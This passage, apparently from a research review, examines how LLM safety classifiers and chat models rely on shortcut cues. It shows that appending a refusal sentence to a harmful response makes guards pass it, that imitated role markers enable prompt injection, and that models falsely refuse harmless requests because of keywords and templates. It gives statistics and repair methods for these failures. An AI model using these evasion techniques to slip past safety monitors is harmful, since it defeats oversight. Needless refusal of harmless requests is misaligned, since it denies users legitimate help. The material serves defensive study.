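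Two successive shortcuts don't prove that there will always be another, but later studies found similar patterns. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes on identical passages with different role markers, so the probes could not learn differences in content. When they gave models text written in a user's style but marked as coming from a tool, the internal states mostly resembled those for user text. They argue that developers who train models to recognise one attack after another will always be behind, because the models still infer a text's source from features that an attacker can imitate.

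*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether protection against one false cue carries over to another. A two-layer network can identify roles reliably by looking back to the most recent genuine role marker, but the small two-layer model in the study first learned to infer roles from content. After training against misleading content, it relied on structure instead but did not distinguish genuine markers from imitations, so it became vulnerable to imitation markers that it had previously resisted. In Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, training against either kind of false cue worked well on new examples of that kind but gave little or no protection against the other.

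Added examples have had similarly narrow effects in filters. Shire and Kim trained classifiers on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts they had written themselves, but many remained on prompts from public datasets, even when they added more examples. They did not try examples matched to the public datasets, which might have worked better.

The best counter-evidence comes from training that varies many features at once. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on a wide range of instruction conflicts while another model kept searching for text that would defeat the current version. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so a model that refused everything suspicious would score badly. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, with gains on several kinds of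 task absent from the training data. Robustness against human attackers who adapted their methods rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

Developers may therefore be able to weaken many shortcuts at once without identifying each one. But Guo and colleagues measured whether the model followed the right instruction, not which features it used to identify that instruction. Moving the same line between the system instructions and the user's text, as in the GPT-3.5 experiment, would show whether the model had become more sensitive to roles or had learned more cues.

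The position gap may not end the cycle either. Edelman and colleagues note that its developers did not test it against text that imitates the role markers.

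## How far can someone who knows the cue steer a safety classifier?

Injection filters screen incoming text. Many services also run a guard model that checks a chat model's response before the user sees it. These response guards provide the clearest measurements of a safety shortcut, because an experimenter can add one sentence to a harmful response and leave the rest unchanged, so the correct verdict stays the same. The guard also outputs a verdict, so the experiment doesn't need a second model to interpret its output.

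Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guards this way in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, using a sentence of refusal as the cue. They suspected that guards learn to treat a refusal as proof that a response is harmless, even when the rest of the response gives harmful help.

### Refusals in the training data

A response guard learns from examples of harmless and harmful responses. Feng and colleagues explain that developers often get the harmless examples from safety-trained models, which mostly refuse harmful prompts, and the harmful examples from models without safety training. This choice of models makes refusals correlate with the harmless label.

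WildGuardMix, a widely used public dataset, was built slightly differently. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *WildGuard* that they sent each prompt to a mix of models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labelled the responses, and the researchers re-sorted any that didn't match the instruction. Since the instruction asked for one or the other, a response was unlikely to do both.

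Feng and colleagues counted the labels of responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and in GR-Train, a second public dataset.

| Response | Label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal | Harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance | Harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance | Harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

On these examples, the rule "refusals are harmless and everything else is harmful" would be right 89% of the time in WildGuardMix and 93% of the time in GR-Train. None of the refusals in WildGuardMix are labelled harmful, so training on these examples never penalises a guard for assuming that a refusal is harmless. In GR-Train, 0.6% of refusals are labelled harmful.

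A refusal, unlike the word "What" in VLGuard, is real evidence that a response is safe, because a response that only refuses is harmless. A refusal becomes a shortcut cue when a guard gives it the same weight in a response that also contains harmful instructions.

### The detection failure rate

Feng and colleagues measure the effect with the detection failure rate, the share of all harmful test responses that a guard catches in their original form but passes as harmless once they contain a refusal sentence. Each response gets three versions, one for each of three refusal sentences, and counts as a failure if any version passes:

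DFR = (1/|D_H|) · Σ_{x ∈ D_H} max_{p ∈ P} 1[g(x) = H and g(T_p(x)) = U]

D_H is the set of harmful test responses, and |D_H| is their number. P is the set of three refusal sentences, and T_p(x) is the response x with sentence p added. The guard's verdict g is H for harmful or U for unharmful. The bracketed term is 1 when the verdict changes from H to U and 0 otherwise.

The detection failure rate counts only harmful responses that a guard catches without the added sentence but misses with it, so it can't exceed the share caught without the sentence. This makes weak guards look better than they are. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing the detection failure rate by the share caught. The control column shows the results of the same test with three sentences that aren't refusals, one of which is a fact about the capital of France. The test set contains 282 harmful responses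 from WildGuardMix's test data.

| Guard | Caught originally | Detection failure rate | Control sentences | Share of caught responses lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% | 56% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% | 29% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% | 28% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% | 10% |
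| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% | 7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% | 8% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% | 8% |

WildGuard-7B, which was trained on WildGuardMix, missed a third of the harmful responses when they were unchanged and more than half of the rest when one sentence was added, or about 70% in total. The control sentences changed almost none of its verdicts, so extra text alone can't explain the additional misses.

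Counting the best of three attempts can exaggerate an effect, as it did in the tests of opening words in vision-language models. It did not exaggerate the effect for WildGuard-7B, because one of the three sentences produced the full 37.72% by itself. For GuardReasoner-1B, the most effective single sentence in the set reached 17.44%, and trying six sentences instead of three raised the combined rate from 21.71% to 28.11%.

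WildGuard-7B's failure rate was even higher on responses from two other datasets, at 54.82% on Aegis2 and 45.24% on BeaverTails. Feng and colleagues also found the effect at every position they tried in the response. This differs from the shallow alignment of chat models, where the first few tokens matter most, and it makes sense because the classifier processes the whole response before classifying it. But they report control sentences for only one test set and one position, so ordinary instability may account for some of the failures elsewhere.

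### Partial and complete refusals

Feng and colleagues tested whether a guard reacts to single words or to the meaning of a whole sentence by splitting two refusal sentences into parts and trying increasingly complete versions on WildGuard-7B. As the sentences became more complete, the failure rate rose from 4.63% to 21.35% for one and from 7.12% to 37.72% for the other. A fragment that kept some of the same words but did not express a refusal had no effect. Length is unlikely to explain the rise, because complete control sentences had almost no effect.

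The cue is therefore more abstract than an opening word such as "share". Three other refusals with different wording also caused failures in all seven guards for which the researchers report results, although the most effective wording varied between guards. A filter that deleted one stock phrase would leave most of the problem in place.

Five of the guards also classify whether a response is a refusal. When a refusal sentence changed WildGuard-7B's harm verdict, the guard also relabelled the response as a refusal 61.6% of the time, compared with 18.6% for Qwen3Guard-8B. In many failures, therefore, the guard still classified the response as compliance, so misclassifying the whole response as a refusal can't explain them.

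### Did the training data cause the difference?

The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2 or a dataset derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which explain the danger, offer another kind of help or redirect the conversation. These guards failed about 5% of the time, at most 1.4 percentage points more than with the control sentences. The guards trained on WildGuardMix and GR-Train failed at least 10 points more often than with the controls.

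The cue explanation predicts this pattern, but the guards come from different developers, whose other choices could also have affected the result. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the 4B Nemotron guard failed less often than GuardReasoner-8B. Writing out reasoning before the verdict can't explain it either, because both of those guards do so.

It is also unclear why Aegis2's extra responses would help. They include harmless responses that don't refuse, which weaken the rule that anything other than a refusal is harmful, but no harmful responses that contain a refusal, which would directly contradict the rule that refusals are harmless. The extra responses may help by reducing gradient starvation. If refusals make up fewer of the harmless examples, more of the training signal remains for learning to recognise harm. Training copies of one model on WildGuardMix, with and without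 some harmful responses that contain refusals, would test the cause much better.

Within a family, the smaller guard was usually more vulnerable. Feng and colleagues compared two sizes each of GuardReasoner, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard on two test sets, with the refusal in three positions. The smaller guard had the higher failure rate in 16 of the 18 comparisons, by an average of 6 to 7.5 points depending on the family. This pattern may not hold for other changes in wording. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), paraphrases reversed 60% of the confident "unsafe" verdicts from Granite Guardian 8B, but only 36% of those from the 2B version.

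### The same cue in general-purpose judges

Researchers often use a chat model with a grading prompt instead of a purpose-built guard, especially to score safety benchmarks. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight models of both kinds on 300 harmful replies, adding fixed text around each reply. Adding a brief refusal reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts and 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's, but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 0.3% of those from gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open guard from OpenAI.

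Judges can give different verdicts on identical input, so Zhou and colleagues also scored the unchanged replies repeatedly. GPT-4o-mini's verdict changed on only 0.5% of them. When they took the majority of three verdicts on each altered reply, 18.2% were still reversed, so repeating the query would not solve the problem.

A shorter grading prompt, which told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only usable harmful content, cut the reversals from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt already said that a refusal followed by operational detail is unsafe, so that warning alone wasn't enough. The model could evidently detect the harm, and the shorter prompt changed how much weight it gave to the refusal.

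An earlier study, *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), found the same weakness in older models. It had 11 judge models compare a reply with the same reply after an apology was added at the start. The correct answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time, while Command R usually preferred the original when it didn't call a tie. In a more realistic test, with replies from two different models, adding an apology to one reply shifted its win rate by at most 15 points. A benchmark whose judge favours apologies could still rank a model as safer because it apologises before it helps, even if nobody intended to exploit this bias.

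### Switching off parts of the network

Feng and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guards. They froze the weights and gave each attention head (a part that moves information between tokens) and each neuron an on/off switch. They then searched for a setting M of all the switches that minimised

L = λ_c · L_correct(M) + λ_s · L_shortcut(1 − M) + γ · L_sparse

The first term rewards the components left on for giving the original guard's correct verdicts. The second uses 1 − M, which reverses every switch so that only the components M turns off are active, and rewards those components for reproducing the shortcut's mistakes. The third penalises turning off too many components. λ_c, λ_s and γ weight the three terms. The search used up to 300 cases in which a refusal had changed a guard's verdict, along with 150 ordinary refusals and compliant responses for most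 guards. The researchers then permanently disabled the selected components.

They left out the two Nemotron guards, which had little to repair. Across the other seven, the average failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and WildGuard-7B's fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. The share of components switched off ranged from 0.7% in Qwen3Guard-8B to 8.6% in WildGuard-7B. The average failure rate also fell on BeaverTails, which was not used in the search, from 17.00% to 4.00%. The two GuardReasoner models improved least and still failed 11.70% and 8.51% of the time on the main test.

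Ordinary performance, measured by average F1 score, fell only slightly, from 75.26% to 74.96%. F1 combines the share of harmful responses caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The share of harmful responses caught rose from 71.63% to 76.70%, so a larger share of the alarms must have been false.

False alarms on the test's 1,406 harmless responses, calculated from the published scores, rose from about 29 to 47 for WildGuard-7B and from about 79 to 168 for Llama Guard 3 1B. They rose for all seven guards. Masking therefore made the guards stricter in general, and a stricter guard would let fewer altered responses through even if it still relied on the shortcut. The extra strictness seems too small to explain WildGuard-7B's thirteenfold drop in failures, but it may explain a good part of the drop for Llama Guard 3 1B. A fair comparison would lower the original guard's threshold until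 it raised as many false alarms as the guard did after masking.

The guards also became slightly worse at recognising real refusals, identifying 96.89% of them on average, down from 98.88%. Removing only neurons from WildGuard-7B cut its failure rate to zero, but the guard then caught just 30% of harmful responses, so a low failure rate alone is weak evidence that a guard works well.

The tests of the repair used the same three refusal sentences as the search, so it is unclear how well the repair works against other wordings. Masking adds no knowledge of harm, yet the masked WildGuard-7B recognised most of the harmful responses that a refusal had previously caused it to miss, so it must already have been able to recognise the harm in them. This fits a combination of the first two explanations, in which a learned cue overrides a harm signal that the model already has.

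### What an adversary must know

Public training data make a cue easy to find. Anyone can count the labels in WildGuardMix and see that refusals are always labelled harmless, without querying the guard. But secrecy gives limited protection. The developers of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard haven't disclosed how refusals and labels are distributed in their data, but sentences based on common refusals in WildGuardMix still changed 18.09% of all verdicts for Llama Guard 3 1B. Chat models refuse in similar words, so an outsider could guess this cue. The evidence is much weaker for the 8B versions of both guards, whose failure rates on the main test were only about two percentage points above those for the control sentences.

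A cue that steers one guard may not steer another. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a different kind of introduction, which gave the harmful text a respectable purpose, changed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts but only 1.0% of GPT-4o-mini's. No added text changed more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts, which is no more than that guard's verdicts ordinarily vary.

A cue that predicts the labels does not always affect a guard's decisions, either. Demirkiran and Ernstberger studied guards that approve or block the actions of AI agents in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026). In one dataset, a tag around text from outside sources appeared in all 352 unsafe steps and in 321 of the 868 safe ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74% of the safe steps with the tag and under 1% of those without it, which looks like heavy reliance on the tag.

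The researchers then reworded only the tag in each of 64 steps. Claude Haiku 4.5's blocking rate fell by 8.33 points, compared with 1.56 points when only the formatting changed. It still blocked every unsafe action, so the edit only removed false alarms. GPT-5.6 Luna had also blocked safe steps about 10 points more often when they were tagged, but rewording the tag had no net effect on its blocking rate. The new tag also marked the text as untrusted, so both guards may have used that information, which is a legitimate reason for caution. The experiment shows why Feng and colleagues' label counts would not have been enough without the inserted sentences.

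Random rewording is a less dependable way to change a verdict. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), rewording instructions in English changed the verdicts of general-purpose models acting as guards at most 1.4 points more often than a placebo edit did. Translation had a larger effect. The paraphrasing results for Granite Guardian suggest the opposite, so some guards may be unstable enough that an adversary needs no particular cue. A guard that resists refusal sentences can still be unreliable in general. Qwen3Guard-8B had one of the lowest failure rates in Feng's test, but in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), its accuracy fell from 91.0% on published prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones.

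An adversary also needs some control over the text the guard reads. Feng and colleagues edited finished responses, but in a live service the chat model writes them, so the user would have to make that model produce both the refusal and the harmful help. The detection failure rate therefore measures a weakness in the guard, and attacks on the whole service could succeed much less often.

### Provoking refusals of legitimate requests

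Someone could also exploit a guard's false alarms to stop other people from using a service. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with guards that check images and text together. They slightly altered photographs of everyday scenes and paired each one with ordinary requests, such as editing it or answering a question about it. In such an attack, the person making the request would be an innocent user who had found the picture online.

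The four guards almost never blocked these requests with the original photographs, but they blocked 75.6% to 85.9% with the altered ones, depending on the guard. Although compressing or blurring the images reduced the effect on Llama Guard 3 Vision, the guard still blocked more than 60% of the requests. Text guards have a similar weakness. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of legitimate requests.

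The image attack requires far more knowledge than the refusal cue. Shi and colleagues needed the guard's weights to calculate the changes, and images made for one guard caused only 0.7% to 3.7% of requests to fail with another. They attribute this to differences in how the guards encode images. The altered patterns also aren't shortcut cues in the strict sense, since the researchers computed them from the trained guard instead of finding them in its training data. A service could probably avoid most of these false alarms by blocking a request only when two different guards both flag it, but it would then miss harmful requests that only one of them catches.

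Simple phrases have been less effective in this direction. When Zhou and colleagues added text that made harmless refusals sound dangerous, no language-model judge changed more than 2.3% of its correct verdicts. In requests, however, alarming vocabulary can trigger refusals even when nobody is trying to provoke them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, in which chat models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms associated with attacks and 11.2% of the others. The requests with those terms may also have involved riskier tasks, which could explain part of the difference.

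## Does removing the known cues remove the weakness?

Once developers know that a word or a template triggers refusals, they can change the training so that this cue no longer predicts the label. Two studies from 2026 tried this on chat models and on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Both cut false refusals by more than half in their main experiments, but the models still refused far more harmless requests than they had before safety training.

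### Harmful requests without the harm

Much of the wording in a harmful request is harmless. A request for a fake testimonial video may begin with "Can you help me" and mention making a video, as many innocent requests do. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that safety training links these harmless parts, which they call refusal triggers, to refusal along with the harmful ones.

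To isolate the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each harmful training query. If GPT-4o refused to answer the stripped query, they repeated the removal. For example, a request for how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for how to access the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then reworded each stripped query at three levels, from a close paraphrase to a new request that could leave out any of the original objects and actions.

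The main experiment used an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B that answered most harmful requests. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned it to minimise

α · (loss on harmful queries) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless queries)

When the model trained only on refusals (α = 1), it refused 100% of the stripped queries and 96.39% of the most heavily reworded ones. A model that had learned to refuse everything would do the same, so this is weak evidence for triggers. With harmless data mixed in (α = 0.2), the model refused 71.37% and 45.38%, respectively. The untuned model had refused 3.63% and 2.01%, so the drop from 71.37% to 45.38% can't be due only to the rewordings sounding less alarming.

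The training responses matter as well as the queries. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates each safety-training response into a refusal statement and a rationale, and identifies the refusal statement as a significant cause of false refusals. Ding and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about stock apologies in vision-language models.

Refusal may also spread between prompts that are similar overall, not just through particular words they share. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) estimated how strongly training on one prompt affects the model's response to another. Training on harmful prompts particularly strongly affected responses to harmless prompts that sounded harmful. If refusal spreads because the model processes the two kinds of prompt alike, there may be no single word for a developer to correct.

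### Training on matched harmless requests

Xue and colleagues then paired the stripped queries with ordinary answers and used them as the harmless half of the training data. There were only 248 of these queries, compared with about 22,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the results for Llama-3.

| Test | Untuned | Generic harmless data | Matched harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
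| False refusals, everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| False refusals, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| False refusals, database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| False refusals, harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| False refusals, hard prompts from OR-Bench | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Harmful answers, SorryBench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
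| Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

The largest improvement is in mathematics, but refusal triggers don't explain it well. Xue and colleagues suggest that words such as "inject" and "drop" made the model refuse database queries, but grade-school mathematics has few such words. The model also refused the mathematics problems more often than the stripped queries (95.75% against 71.37%, if both figures come from the same training mixture), even though the mathematics problems resemble the harmful training queries much less.

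A difference between the two datasets is a more likely cause. If every harmless example comes from Alpaca, a model can learn to answer whatever resembles Alpaca and refuse everything else. That rule fails when the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones. The training method also matters, since the same model refused no mathematics problems after reinforcement learning with the generic data.

A second comparison supports using close matches. When Xue and colleagues trained on reworded versions of the stripped queries, false refusals on Koala rose from 21.11% to 54.56% with the second level of rewording and to 60.34% with the third. The third-level result is slightly worse than that with Alpaca, even though the reworded examples came from the same harmful queries.

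Matched data increased harmful answers on SorryBench from 1.36% to 7.95%, and from 8.22% to 25.33% with reinforcement learning. The researchers counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, so some of the increase may be evasive or harmless responses. Some of it may also be real, because correct refusals can depend on the same words as false ones. *Which Words a Model Fears* found that replacing the word that most affected refusal also made models refuse harmful prompts less often, although their responses became only slightly more harmful.

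The model still refused more than half of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench and the hard OR-Bench set. Matched data largely stopped it from refusing mathematics but helped much less with requests that are hard to distinguish from harmful ones.

### Templates and keywords in reasoning models

Chat templates can also be a cue. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that safety decisions in various chat models rely too much on the template between the request and the response. They call this template-anchored safety alignment and report that detaching safety decisions from the template is a promising defence.

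Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, studied templates and alarming keywords together. Their main measure of template dependence is a gap:

Δ = average of (safe responses with the template − safe responses without it)

Both terms are percentages of harmful requests, and the average is over three benchmarks. The template includes the user and assistant markers, and sometimes a system prompt with an instruction to reason first.

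A template tells the model that it is answering someone, although it doesn't make a request harmful. In one published example, a model refused to write fake reviews, but when given the same request without the template, it began reasoning as if it were the shop owner planning them. Part of the gap may therefore come from the model losing track of its role. Exploiting the gap also requires control over the template, which people who run an open model have but users of a hosted service usually don't.

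Liu and colleagues divide reinforcement learning into three phases. In the first 40 steps, rewards, false refusals and the template gap rose quickly, which they interpret as the model learning to link the template to refusal. From step 40 to step 100, the gap narrowed while false refusals kept rising, which they attribute to the model shifting towards keywords. After step 100, rewards levelled off near the maximum and the training signal became very weak.

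The last phase follows from the training method, GRPO, which compares several responses to the same request. Response i gets an advantage of

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (sd(r) + ε)

where r holds the responses' rewards and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If all the responses are refusals with the maximum reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request, even if it refused because of a keyword. This resembles gradient starvation, but a model that refused for the right reason would also stop learning.

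The evidence for the second phase is ambiguous for a different reason. A model that becomes more cautious about everything will also refuse more harmful requests without the template, which narrows the gap. General caution would explain the rise in false refusals just as well as a shift to keywords would.

### Finding the words and hiding the template

To find the keywords, Liu and colleagues mask one token of a harmful request at a time and measure how much the probability of a known refusal changes. The token sensitivity score of token x_i is

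TSS(x_i) = | average over t of [log π(y_t | x with x_i masked, c, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, c, y_<t)] |

Here π is the model's probability, x is the request, c is the model's written reasoning, and y_t is token t of the refusal. The researchers average the score over three versions of the template. They keep the highest-scoring tokens from each request, up to 15 or half of the request's tokens, whichever is fewer.

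The score doesn't distinguish a shortcut cue from a core feature, because masking the word that makes a request harmful should also change the refusal. It also doesn't measure the direction of the change. The reasoning stays fixed, so any reference in it to the harm remains visible after the researchers mask the word.

The repair doesn't require that distinction. GPT-4o writes a harmless request around the selected words, for example about academic study or defending a system, and another model answers it. The words then appear in both harmful and harmless training requests. In supervised fine-tuning, adding these examples reduced false refusals from 48.67% to 28.00%. Using randomly chosen words reduced them to 35.33%, so much of the benefit came from adding related harmless requests, regardless of the words used. Choosing words by score helped more clearly on harmful requests, where the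 share of safe responses fell from 90.20% to 85.86% with selected words and to 80.22% with random ones.

For the template, Liu and colleagues use consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way with and without a cue. The model writes a response y with the template visible. If the response scores above 0.8 out of 1, training adds the penalty

L_cf = −log π(y | x with the template hidden)

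The software hides the template by preventing the model from attending to its tokens. The penalty is small when the model would give the same response without the template.

### Fixing one cue at a time

The most informative experiment applied each repair separately to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model. The table gives averages over three tests with harmful requests and three with harmless ones. The figures without the template are calculated from the published results.

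| Training | Safe responses, with template | Safe responses, without template | Template gap | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 46.42% | 45.20% | 1.22 | 1.67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.91% | 93.37% | 6.54 | 74.33% |
| – keyword repair only | 98.40% | 85.46% | 12.94 | 28.67% |
| – template repair only | 99.27% | 96.62% | 2.64 | 70.00% |
| – both repairs | 97.07% | 93.44% | 3.63 | 31.00% |
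| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.20% | 77.37% | 12.83 | 48.67% |
| – keyword repair only | 85.86% | 71.50% | 14.35 | 28.00% |
| – template repair only | 91.06% | 86.24% | 4.82 | 48.00% |
| – both repairs | 86.11% | 82.54% | 3.57 | 33.67% |

With reinforcement learning, repairing only the keywords cut false refusals from 74.33% to 28.67% but nearly doubled the template gap, from 6.54 to 12.94 points. Repairing only the template reduced the gap to 2.64 points but left false refusals at 70%. With both repairs, false refusals were 31% and the gap was 3.63 points. Each repair therefore mainly affected the cue it was designed for.

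With both repairs, the gap shrank because safety with the template fell by nearly three points. Safety without the template barely changed, with safe responses to 93.44% of harmful requests compared with 93.37% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The main improvement in this model was that it refused far fewer harmless requests while staying about as safe without the template. In Qwen3-4B, a smaller reasoning model, the repairs did improve safety without the template, from 86.09% to 92.92%.

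False refusals still averaged 31% across three sets of harmless requests (17%, 29% and 47%), far above the untuned model's 1.67%. That comparison is a little unfair, because the untuned model also gave unsafe responses to more than half of the harmful requests. But the remaining false refusals can't all be unavoidable caution, because none of these harmless requests called for a refusal.

The rate after ordinary reinforcement learning may be high because those runs seem to have had no penalty for refusing too much. The only harmless requests Liu and colleagues list in the training data are the matched ones, which those runs left out. Their experiment doesn't show that matched requests work better than generic ones, but Xue and colleagues' comparison does.

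### Did the template replace the keywords?

The wider gap after the keyword repair suggests that the model began to rely more on the template once keywords became unreliable. This would support the argument from the work on prompt injection that patching one shortcut leads models to another. But the model may already have depended on the template before the repair. A harmful request without its template still contains alarming words, so a model that reacts to those words will refuse it anyway. Once the model stops reacting to them, its dependence on the template becomes visible.

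Image classifiers have the same ambiguity. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) trained networks to distinguish city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object each matched the car 95% of the time. With standard training, accuracy dropped by 14.6 points when only the background didn't match, 11.3 points when only the object didn't, and 68.5 points when neither did. A method that corrected only for the background reduced the drop to 4.2 points for a mismatched background and 56.5 points when neither matched, but increased it to 26.9 points for a mismatched object.

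The drop for unusual objects more than doubled, which Li and colleagues describe as mitigating one shortcut and amplifying another. However, the background was still a helpful cue in those images, and the corrected network had stopped using it. When both cues were misleading, the corrected network did better than the original. Correcting for both cues reduced the three drops to 10.9, 3.6 and 16.4 points.

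The equivalent test for a chat model would use harmful requests without the template or the alarming words. The repaired model might do worse than the original on this test if the keyword repair increased its reliance on the template, but it should do no worse if the repair only exposed a reliance that was already there. Liu and colleagues' ablation does not include this test.

Their training curves are some evidence of a real shift. With the keyword repair active, the template gap rose to about 65 points early in reinforcement learning, then fell after they added the consistency penalty. But the run without the penalty finished with a gap of only 12.94 points. Unless the measurements used very different requests, most of the early gap must have disappeared without the penalty.

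The shift was also small in supervised fine-tuning, where the keyword repair widened the gap by 1.5 points. In reinforcement learning, most of the increase came from one of the three benchmarks, StrongReject, where the gap rose from 6.82 to 21.08 points. One cue may therefore have partly replaced another, but the evidence is much weaker than the near-doubling of the average suggests.

### Template gaps before safety training

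Not every template gap comes from the safety training in these experiments. Qwen3-4B had a gap of 13.75 points before Liu and colleagues trained it, 13.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 5.38 after reinforcement learning with both repairs. The developers' earlier training may have caused its dependence on the template, or the model may need the template to identify its role.

The average gap can also be small when the effects on individual benchmarks are large. In the untuned 14B model, removing the template made responses safer on two benchmarks, by 3.20 and 13.10 points, and less safe on the third, by 12.44 points. These gaps nearly cancelled out, averaging −1.29 points, but the average absolute gap was 9.58 points. The same calculation for the untuned 7B model gives 3.89 points instead of 1.22, slightly more than the 3.63 points after both repairs.

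Repeated runs on Qwen3-1.7B make it unlikely that the repairs' benefits are due to chance. Across three seeds, the average gap after supervised fine-tuning was 23.80 points without the repairs and 11.92 with them. The untuned model's gap was 6.34 points, so the repairs removed a large part of the dependence that fine-tuning added to this model, but not all of it.

### New cues in matched data

Matching the keywords can introduce other differences between harmful and harmless requests. In Xue and colleagues' filing cabinet example, GPT-4o made the request harmless by adding "legally and securely". If such phrases are common in the harmless half of the data, a model can learn to answer requests that contain them. Liu and colleagues' matched requests often state an educational or defensive purpose, which could also become a cue.

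A stated purpose can be a legitimate reason to answer, but anyone can add one to a harmful request. Liu and colleagues partly tested this risk by combining StrongReject with persuasion attacks, and the repaired 7B model still gave safe responses to 98.61% of those requests. A more precise test would add the exact phrases common in the matched data to harmful requests.

Liu and colleagues also tested the model on 150 harmful requests and 150 matched harmless ones. It refused 94.67% of the harmless requests after ordinary reinforcement learning and 32.67% after the repairs. The rate of safe responses to the harmful requests stayed at about 98%. This is strong evidence that the repaired model no longer refused on keywords alone. But the same procedure produced the harmless requests for both training and this test, so the model could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style or its typical harmless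 purposes.

Developers have used the approach on a much larger scale. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard model, reports 155,769 harmless counterparts to harmful prompts. Each counterpart changes the intent of the harmful prompt but keeps its topic and, where possible, its alarming vocabulary. According to the paper, the model can then tell the two apart only by intent. That would be true only if changing the intent caused no other consistent differences in wording.

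More counterexamples may not be enough for every cue. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) found that preventing easily learned shortcuts took a smaller proportion of counterexamples. For shortcuts that were harder to learn, such as matching words between a question and a passage, adjusting the proportion alone was not enough.

### Consistency training against jailbreaks

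Consistency training can target cues other than templates. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used it against text that people put around a harmful request, such as instructions to play a character who never refuses. They selected requests that a model refused without this text but answered with it, then tested two methods.

The output method trains the model to give its original refusal to the wrapped request. The activation method makes the model's internal states on the wrapped request resemble those on the plain one, by minimising the average of

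‖h(wrapped) − h₀(plain)‖²

where h₀ is the internal state before training and h is the state during training. The average covers all layers and the tokens at the end that both versions share.

In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the output method cut attack success on the ClearHarm benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two benchmarks, attack success was 5.7% with the output method and 38.1% with the activation method. However, after the output method the model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% after the activation method.

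The output method may have turned the wrapper into a new cue. Every wrapped request in its training data was harmful and paired with a refusal, so a model could learn to refuse anything in a wrapper instead of ignoring the wrapper. This would explain why the model answered fewer harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, but not why it also answered fewer of XSTest's plain questions. That second drop suggests that the model became more cautious in general. Irpan and colleagues expected that adding suitable harmless examples would solve the problem, but did not test this.

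In the supervised version of their method, Liu and colleagues likewise applied the consistency penalty only to harmful requests. The model could therefore have learned to refuse when the template is missing. Measuring false refusals without the template would show whether it did, but they published gaps only for harmful requests.

Consistency training also depends on people choosing which cues to vary and on the model already responding well without them. If the model refuses plain requests because of an unnoticed cue, training can make it rely on that cue more consistently.

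### Resistance to unseen attacks

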